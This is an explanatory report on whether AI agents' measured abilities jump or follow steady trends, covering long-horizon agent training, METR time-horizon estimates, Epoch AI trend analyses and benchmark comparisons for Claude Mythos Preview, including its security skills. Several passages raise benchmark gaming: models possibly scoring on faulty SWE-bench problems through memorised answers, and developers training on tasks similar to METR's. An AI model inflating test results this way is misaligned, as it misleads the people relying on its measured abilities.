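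Those files also changed how the agent worked. Once, a helper stopped watching a job before it had finished, which could have left expensive hardware idle. The agent added a rule against this to every helper's instructions. When the mistake happened again, the rule was built into the harness, which then prevented helpers from stopping early, and the problem didn't come back. The agent's own parameters stayed the same throughout the ten days. Nijkamp and colleagues had no comparison run without the files, so the case shows that such work is possible but not how much the files helped.

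### Training on longer examples

Developers often train agents on records of a stronger model doing similar jobs. The later parts of these records contain much of what an agent needs on a long job, such as recovering from a failed command or checking the final result. Cutting long records short saves training time but can lose these examples.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same records, cut off at a different length for each version. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each version then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, eight times.

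| Length of training records | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least six times in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 10 hours | 24 | 78 | 4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 22 hours | 25 | 97 | 8 |
| 12,000 tokens | 35 hours | 29 | 111 | 9 |
| 16,000 tokens | 51 hours | 26 | 110 | 9 |

Tripling the length of the records, from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, raised the number of successful attempts by 42%. The number of tasks that the model solved reliably, in at least six of eight attempts, more than doubled. Lengthening the records further, to 16,000 tokens, made training take 43% longer, and the model solved fewer tasks.

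The model trained on the longest records was also too persistent. Its successful runs took an average of 12.7 rounds of commands to get the same result that the 12,000-token version reached in 10.8. Models trained on the shortest records tended to give up too early. Dang and colleagues think the longest records were harder to learn from because jobs differ more as they go on. Many records start in much the same way, but each late stage may be nearly unique, so there are few examples of any one situation to learn from.

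The researchers got better results by training the model first on the early parts of all the records, then on only those later parts it could already predict fairly well. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts from 9 to 14. They tested only one small model, so the best length for a leading model could be very different. Still, the result suggests that developers can get more out of long examples by choosing them well, without collecting more.

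### Several agents at once

Some jobs divide easily among agents. One of the Odysseys tasks is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a game, a hotel and local food at each. Thirty agents could take one stadium each. Each would start with a clean history, so a mistake about Boston couldn't lead to another about Chicago. If one part failed, only that part would need redoing. Dividing the job mainly keeps errors from spreading and saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that have to go right.

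Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero on tasks of this kind when they worked alone with 100 steps. They typically got stuck in the first phase, collecting game schedules, and never reached the hotels. Jang and colleagues suggest that a team of agents would help, but they didn't test one.

Strictly sequential jobs leave much less work to divide among agents. In the running-sum test, a second agent can't start until the first reports its total, and each handover adds a chance of error. Several models can still attempt the same step and vote on the answer, which removes random slips but not mistakes that most of them share. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B, allowing as much text for voting as step-by-step reasoning would have used. Voting helped only slightly, and reasoning did far better.

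Adding agents doesn't guarantee that any of them will check the work, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, such as a conflicting search result, but in nearly nine out of ten of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool did flag a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error. An AI model classified the runs. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often teams of agents catch mistakes and go on to succeed. Still, an agent whose only task was to look for contradictory evidence would have had something to find in most of these runs.

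### Do long tasks fail for different reasons?

Most of the changes so far work by making individual steps more accurate or by giving the agent more chances. If agents fail at long tasks for reasons that don't affect short ones, improving on short tasks may not help them with long ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* using HORIZON, a test that starts with short tasks agents can do and lengthens them by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

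In all four settings, success stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, most of all on the robot tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 96% of the shortest robot tasks, then 26%, 11% and 4% as they got longer. If subtasks failed independently at the original rate, it would take about 36 of them to bring success down to 26%, but the researchers had lengthened the tasks only slightly. Compounding can't explain that drop, so something about combining the subtasks must have made each of them harder.

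An AI judge sorted the failures by cause, and it agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40 runs. Bad planning was a leading cause, especially breaking a job into the wrong parts or doing them in the wrong order. Another was forgetting an instruction that was still in the model's context. For example, an agent told to buy only new goods set the right filter, browsed for a long time and then put a refurbished item in the basket.

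Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they tested just two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which is too few to show what happens as models improve. On Odysseys, a separate test of long tasks, GPT-5.4 completed three times as many tasks perfectly as the weaker GPT-5.4 mini. The drop that Wang and colleagues found on web and operating-system tasks may also be overstated, because they built those tests from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, and some of those successes were probably luck.

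The finding about causes is stronger, and it makes a sudden improvement more plausible. If agents often fail on long tasks because they lose track of an instruction, one improvement in planning or memory could help with many jobs. Such a jump would be hard to predict from tests of short tasks, which seldom require an agent to remember an instruction for long.

### Which changes could arrive overnight?

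The table separates changes that a developer can make in an ordinary software update from those that need new training.

| Change | What it requires | Main limit found in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher step limit | A new setting | No benefit to a weak model |
| Trimming the history | A software update | Loses information the job may need later |
| Notes and files that outlast the model's working memory | A software update | No measured comparison without them |
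| Library of skills | A software update, plus brief training of a helper model | Badly chosen skills lower success |
| Several agents | A software update | Little to divide in sequential jobs |
| Longer training examples | New training | Beyond some length, wasted effort |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A prompt for a modest gain, new training for the full one | Costs more time and text per answer |

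The two groups are not sharply divided. The helper that chooses skills in Lin and colleagues' system took about 11 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, so a firm could add one in an afternoon. Ordinary models also managed more additions in the running-sum test when the researchers simply asked them to reason step by step, although models trained to reason managed many more.

How much a software change helps depends on the underlying model. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. The Odysseys results illustrate the difficulty, because someone who had tested only Qwen 3.5-9B would have concluded that the step limit didn't matter. Similarly, a firm could find long unattended runs useless with one model, then find that they work with the next.

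## Have agents' measured abilities jumped or followed a steady trend?

Outside controlled tests, improvements arrive together in new models, but a large enough one would still appear as a jump in the record of released models. METR's time horizons, the longest such record for agents, have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. Some models have landed above the trend line, but measurement error could explain the gaps.

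### METR's series

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR repeated the analysis in January 2026 with more tasks, new testing software and new measurements of 14 models. The horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days among those released since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

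The doubling times differ partly because they cover different periods. On METR's old task set, progress was also faster for later models, with a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks made the trend steeper still, lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

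The table lists some of the leading models. Its last column compares each model's gain over the previous row with the gain expected in that time if horizons double every 131 days.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Gain relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | – |
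| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3 months ahead |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | on trend |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1 month behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3 months ahead |

All rows except the last show METR's January figures. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell to about 4.9 hours, and the comparison with Opus 4.6 uses that figure.

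Progress from one leading model to the next is uneven. The o3 model came seven weeks after the previous leading model and gained three months more progress than the trend implied. The next two models landed on the trend or slightly below it, and Opus 4.6 gained about as much as o3 had. These irregularities largely average out over the whole period. The horizon rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 138 days on average.

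Measurement error alone could produce irregularities this large. Changing the task set raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, which equals nearly three months of progress on the trend and is as large as the apparent jumps of o3 and Opus 4.6.

### Was Claude Opus 4.6 a jump?

Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from 4.9 hours, the 131-day trend implies a horizon of

4.9 × 2^(73/131) ≈ 7.2 hours

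METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above trend. At 131 days per doubling, the model was about three months ahead. With the 89-day doubling time, the expected horizon would be 8.7 hours and the model would be about six weeks ahead. With METR's January estimate of a 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019, it would be nearly six months ahead.

Measurement uncertainty matters even more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom is two months behind the 131-day trend, and the top is nearly 14 months ahead. When two models are compared, the errors they share cancel out, but METR describes the uncertainty in such comparisons as only "a bit smaller", and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

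A handful of tasks produced most of the apparent jump in Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, about 15% of the total, in case models had seen the answers in training. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is almost exactly on the trend.

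Four of the public tasks caused nearly all of that difference. They come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems in which an agent tries to get the highest score it can. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts at them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate.

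If so, Opus 4.6 may have made a real jump in one kind of work. Optimisation tasks suit an agent that can keep trying changes and checking the score, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on other tasks of this type. A firm could see a large improvement over the previous model when speeding up its software, but only ordinary progress on other work. The size of the jump in the overall horizon would then depend on how many optimisation tasks the test includes.

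The horizon estimates also depend on the curve used to relate success to task length. METR tried about ten reasonable alternatives, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% cut would put Opus 4.6 at about 7.8 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon would fall too, though probably by less, since METR found Opus 4.6 the most sensitive to the choice of curve. Opus 4.6 was almost certainly better than Opus 4.5, but its overall score is weak evidence that it beat the trend.

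### The change of pace around 2024

The evidence for a change of pace is stronger. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning programming. It fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reached infinity at a finite date.

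More flexible curves can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. It fitted the curve to the earliest AI models, measured its prediction error for later ones, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated. The main test was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

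Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, which is both a jump and a faster trend. This fits the controlled tests, in which reasoning before answering produced the largest gain of any single change.

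The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it jumped. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two-line model. The two-line model also had the benefit of hindsight, because the analysts specified which AI models were reasoning models.

Reasoning was only one of the changes in those few months. Developers also began using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Because these changes came together, Epoch AI can date the acceleration but can't attribute it to any one of them.

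The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a bend in the trend.

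Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly and developers can therefore reward correct ones automatically and on a large scale. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check, such as advising a client or planning a reorganisation. METR faces the same problem when it designs tests. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so a test made only of such tasks is likely to overstate the models' abilities.

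METR has applied its method to fields other than software and found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons differ widely between fields. For example, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. A jump in one field therefore might not appear in another.

More computing power didn't produce a sudden leap in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes reasonably strong arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was only 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Greenblatt estimates that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement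 learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but he saw no very large jumps.

Progress may have sped up again since then. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought AI's contribution to research had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figure covers only one developer, so it can't show that the whole field sped up.

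### How errors in human times affect the trend

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes people. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A two-hour task could easily take one person 50 minutes and another five hours. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of valid timings.

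Random errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans have little effect on the long-run trend. METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, so even a threefold error in one task's time barely changes the slope. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these estimates throughout the calculation, the doubling time barely changed and the intervals around individual horizons widened by only 14%.

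Errors that are all in the same direction are more serious, and METR's data probably contain at least two kinds. One makes the longest tasks look too long. If 100 tasks all took eight hours but rough estimates ranged from four hours to sixteen, every task listed at sixteen hours would be an overestimate. METR found that correcting for this in its real data might shorten leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

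The other kind of error makes tasks look too short. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so it leaves out an attempt that someone gives up after six hours, even though the failure suggests that the task takes longer than that. METR excluded failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The two corrections work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

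Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people would distort the trend most if they grew with task length. In 346 days, the horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, doubling every 97 days on average. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, but the one-hour estimates are correct, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about six hours and the doubling time 134 days. That is close to the average since 2023, so overestimating the long tasks would explain all of the recent acceleration.

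The error could also hide an acceleration. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and so underestimate the best models' horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has said more generally that a consistent error in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

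### When equal multiples are not equal gains

Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI, so even perfect measurements of human time would not settle what a gain in time horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. To test the approach behind this finding, they repeatedly hid the results for about a fifth of the task families and predicted them from the rest. On average, their two models beat a METR-style baseline on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from predictions for AIs with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

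If models improved steadily, their true time horizons would jump from a few minutes to half an hour and then seem to slow down. METR's chart doesn't show this jump because METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's underlying ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). METR's series may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task that AIs can do. The steady rise doesn't depend on the doubtful conversion, which is reassuring for anyone using the series to look for jumps. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

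The 2-to-30-minute range doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Among existing tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. Fithian and Nguyen warn that this may not continue for longer tasks. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, an ordinary improvement will make some future model seem to jump from one to the other.

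The shape of the trend is also in dispute. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted much better than linear growth in hours or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that several growth curves fit the later data about equally well. The choice of curve affects what counts as a jump, because if growth is already accelerating, the trend predicts a larger gain from the next model and less of that gain is a surprise.

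### Too few long tasks

In 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, but METR's original test had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). Because METR had published the topic of each task, a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that this might distort individual results but couldn't explain six years of exponential growth, or similar trends in other data. This is a good argument for the trend but a much weaker one for any single jump, which may depend on a few of those tasks.

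The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which is still too few to confirm a moderate jump. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that its success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. On that curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, while a model with a 7.2-hour horizon, which would have been exactly on trend, succeeds at about 42% of them. The apparent three-month jump comes to about two extra successes over 31 such tasks. A different but equally reasonable choice of tasks could change the result by that much.

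Saturation makes the problem worse for the best models. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which it starts to fail often. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with a lower end less than half the central estimate and an upper end more than five times the central estimate. A model whose abilities had jumped would be even harder to measure.

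METR reached this point in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and, on the same day, posted its warning about readings above 16 hours. As of August, its published list also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A missing model can make progress look more sudden than it was, because two ordinary gains appear on the chart as one large one.

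For later models, METR has sometimes had to rely more on judgement. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. Readers can't convert a "substantial step" into months ahead of trend or compare it with the gains of o3 and Opus 4.6.

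## Was Claude Mythos Preview a step jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented test case for a step jump, because several groups compared it with a trend and published their calculations. It was about five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models. Against the best models from all developers, its overall lead was only one or two months, too small to be sure of. Its clearest lead over the whole field was in computer security, where the best estimate is seven months.

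Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's previous flagship models, the Opus series, and cost about five times as much to use. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model, dates the first use of an early version inside Anthropic to 24 February. Anthropic thought general release too dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, which it backed with up to $100 million of free use. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely.

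The restricted release doesn't show that there was a jump. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, and a model exactly on trend would have reached the same level some months later.

### Five months ahead of earlier Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card, an account of a model's tests and risks, with each major model. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on hundreds of tests, most of them internal. A straight line through eight leading Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line:

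5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about 5.1 months ahead

Some published figures sound larger because they count months of progress instead of months ahead of the trend line. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, a model five months ahead of the line had made seven months of progress in two months. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates six months of progress in the same two months.

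One outside analysis put it at more than eight months by multiplying the two months by 4.28, the highest ratio Anthropic reported between the late slope and the early one. That ratio treats Opus 4.6 as the start of the new trend, so the late slope depends on only two models, and an error in either score directly changes that slope.

Even the five-month figure is rough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next Mythos model gives Mythos Preview's score as 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Even if the trend line were exactly right, that interval would allow a lead of under three months to more than eight. The interval is wide because most of the tests in the index were too easy for the model, which left few that could measure its level precisely.

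Anthropic considered the choice of tests its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score. It recalculated the slopes without some groups of tests and models to see whether the results depended on them. It also rebuilt the index as it would have stood on each earlier release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release.

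Mythos Preview also made large gains over Opus 4.6 on individual tests. When asked to speed up a language model's training, Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster on average and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. An outside partner gave both models an unpublished machine learning problem with five key insights to discover. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four.

### Ahead of Claude, level with the field

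Many of these gains look smaller when Mythos Preview is compared with other developers' models. The table's scores come from *System Card* (be7a, 2026), a discussion forum post that copied them from Anthropic's system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Best rival listed | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, a school mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
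| Terminal-Bench 2.0, work by typed commands | 65.4% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) | 82.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 56.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, software repair | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) | 77.8% |

On the olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 55 points higher than Anthropic's previous best model but only two points higher than OpenAI's. This was a large jump in mathematics for Claude models, but OpenAI's customers already had a model that was about as good at it. In software repair, however, Mythos Preview beat every listed model by at least 20 points.

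The technology writer Ramez Naam made this argument about the whole index. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to plot them beside other companies' models. On his chart, Claude models go from well below OpenAI's to slightly above them, and the field as a whole doesn't speed up. Because he used Anthropic's own scores for Claude, he and Anthropic disagree mainly about which other models belong on the chart.

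His conversion has at least one fault, since the score it gives Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the one Epoch AI published. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether the analysis is meaningful at all. Mowshowitz thinks it is, but he prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models did poorly on Epoch AI's index because of particular weaknesses, which he expects Mythos Preview to share. If it reached the front anyway, it did better than anyone should have predicted for the next Claude model.

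*How good is Mythos?* separately estimates where Mythos Preview stands relative to the whole field's trend. Running the model's public test results through Epoch AI's own code gives a score of 160.35, which is about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed coding test with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raises the lead to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5. The same analysis puts the model five to seven months ahead on Anthropic's chart, which uses a different index and compares different models. Those two differences together moved the estimate by at least three months, while changing the tests moved it by one.

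Which trend to use depends on the question. A hospital that buys only from Anthropic got a much better model than it had reason to expect, whereas one that always switches to the best supplier gained less. A government needs the field's trend to know what the most capable AI can do this year, but it needs a developer's own record to know how far that developer might advance between two releases. A company that can make seven months of progress in two while catching up might later do the same when it is already in the lead.

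*How good is Mythos?* points out that analysts date other models from general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. The public could first use a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Counting from that date would take two months off Mythos Preview's lead over the field, which is enough to erase it. It would matter less for the comparison with earlier Claude models, because Fable 5 was better than Mythos Preview, and its underlying model was about as far above Anthropic's old trend in June as Mythos Preview had been in April.

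### Seven months or three weeks in security?

The widest disagreement is over security tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of them into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the field's trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was two to three months ahead.

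A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the security tests then available and found a median lead of only 0.75 months for Mythos Preview, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 1.36 months. The optimistic end of Mythos Preview's range was only 2.6 months.

Two versions of Mythos Preview account for part of the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute and Microsoft first tested an early version, and the pooled estimate relied on their results. Glasswing partners received a stronger version in April. The early version completed the Institute's easier simulated network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. Neither model completed a harder network. The April version completed the harder network in three of ten attempts, while every other model still failed all ten.

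The two analyses also combine tests differently. The pooled estimate takes the median across tests, so a large lead on a few of them has little effect. For example, a model that is eight months ahead on two hard tests and exactly on trend on five easier ones has a median lead of zero. In Epoch AI's index, much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests on which it did far better than earlier models. Two of these, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were not yet available for the earlier analysis.

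Epoch AI's figure is therefore the better estimate for the model that partners used, though its interval is wide and it mostly measures one skill, exploiting known flaws. No public test of finding unknown flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at real software. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

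That rise coincided with Glasswing's $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. Results from curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, suggest this. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued that the model's security skills mostly reflected steady improvement, since scores on Cybench, an older test, had risen from 17% to 100% in eighteen months. Mowshowitz agrees in part but thinks the skills arrived sooner than people expected, including people at Anthropic.

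### When the tests run out of room

Saturated tests can hide a jump. On CyberGym, a large set of security tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly what the trend predicted. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as the strongest evidence against a large jump, assuming that a better model could still score above 83%.

Some CyberGym tasks are too vaguely described to solve as intended, so a model can lose marks however capable it is. Epoch AI lowered the test's maximum to 95% in its index and thought even that was probably too high. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its evaluations as saturated. If the real maximum is close to 83%, the test couldn't have shown a jump, and Mythos Preview's on-trend score is little evidence of whether there was one.

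A faulty test can also exaggerate a jump. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had barely moved for almost a year. OpenAI then found serious faults in 82 of the test's 500 problems, which suggests that a model working honestly and without luck could score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which *How good is Mythos?* calculates was ten months ahead of the trend. To score that high, it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, so it may have seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main cause of the model's gains.

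Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the field on SWE-bench Pro, a better test of the same kind of work. This was its largest lead on any sound test outside security. However, Anthropic's detector gave higher estimates of memorisation for SWE-bench Pro than for the older test, so either the lead is partly inflated or the detector is unreliable. On OSWorld, where agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, Mythos Preview was on trend. The evidence for a jump in agentic work therefore comes mainly from software.

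METR's time horizon would be the natural way to settle that question, but the model was at the limit of what METR could measure reliably. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version in March and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. If horizons had doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, they would have reached about 10 hours by 7 April. A 16-hour horizon is three months ahead of that trend, but the interval runs from one month behind to more than ten months ahead.

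*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* tried to get around this limit by using earlier models, whose scores on Anthropic's index had correlated very closely with their time horizons. Extending that relationship gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, at 30 hours. The prediction can't confirm the jump because it assumes that Anthropic's index measured the model accurately.

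### One jump or a faster trend?

Claude Opus 4.7 came nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It scored one point above Anthropic's old trend line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend and well within the error. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on the old line, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not go beyond Mythos Preview. These results are evidence against a general change of pace, but weaker evidence against a jump, because both models belonged to the cheaper Opus series and neither was meant to replace Mythos Preview as the top model.

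They also fit one of the simplest explanations, that Mythos Preview was better because it was bigger. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives two causes as the most likely. One is an unusually large training run, which Anthropic couldn't repeat every few months, and the other is a fluke or a spurt of catching up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of this size usefully. Anthropic credits human research that it won't describe, and says earlier AI models gave no significant help.

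Mythos 5, the next model in the same class, came out on 9 June and shares its underlying model with Fable 5. The old trend predicts a rise of 2.3 points in the 63 days after Mythos Preview:

13.6 × 63 / 365 = 2.3

The actual rise was 2.4 points, from 158.9 to 161.3, so Mythos 5 was almost exactly as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. This matches the column in the invented series at the start where a jump leaves the pace unchanged. Anthropic argued that the gap would have widened if the jump had begun a compounding acceleration. But one successor couldn't settle the matter, because a doubled pace would have added only another 2.3 points, less than the error on each score.

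In July, Opus 5 became the first model in the Opus series to score above the old trend line. It scored 162.1, level with Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". The result makes model size alone a less convincing explanation, unless Anthropic had used its larger models to improve the Opus series.

By September, Anthropic had released a third Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, and recalculated the whole index. On the new scale, Mythos 5 dropped to 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. That gain of 2.5 points since June is, if anything, slightly below the old trend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The released models support this fairly well, since five months after the jump their lead over the old line had neither faded nor clearly grown.

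An overall index can still miss a jump in one skill. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and its findings appear in the same system card. METR thought the model's performance in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model was consistent with above-trend progress in some skills useful for AI research. It also thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. The model remained below expert level in work that needed more judgement.

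Developers may also be using models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an internal model that Anthropic described in August as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not by a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The internal model scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, equal to a little over a month of progress on the old trend. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the difference.

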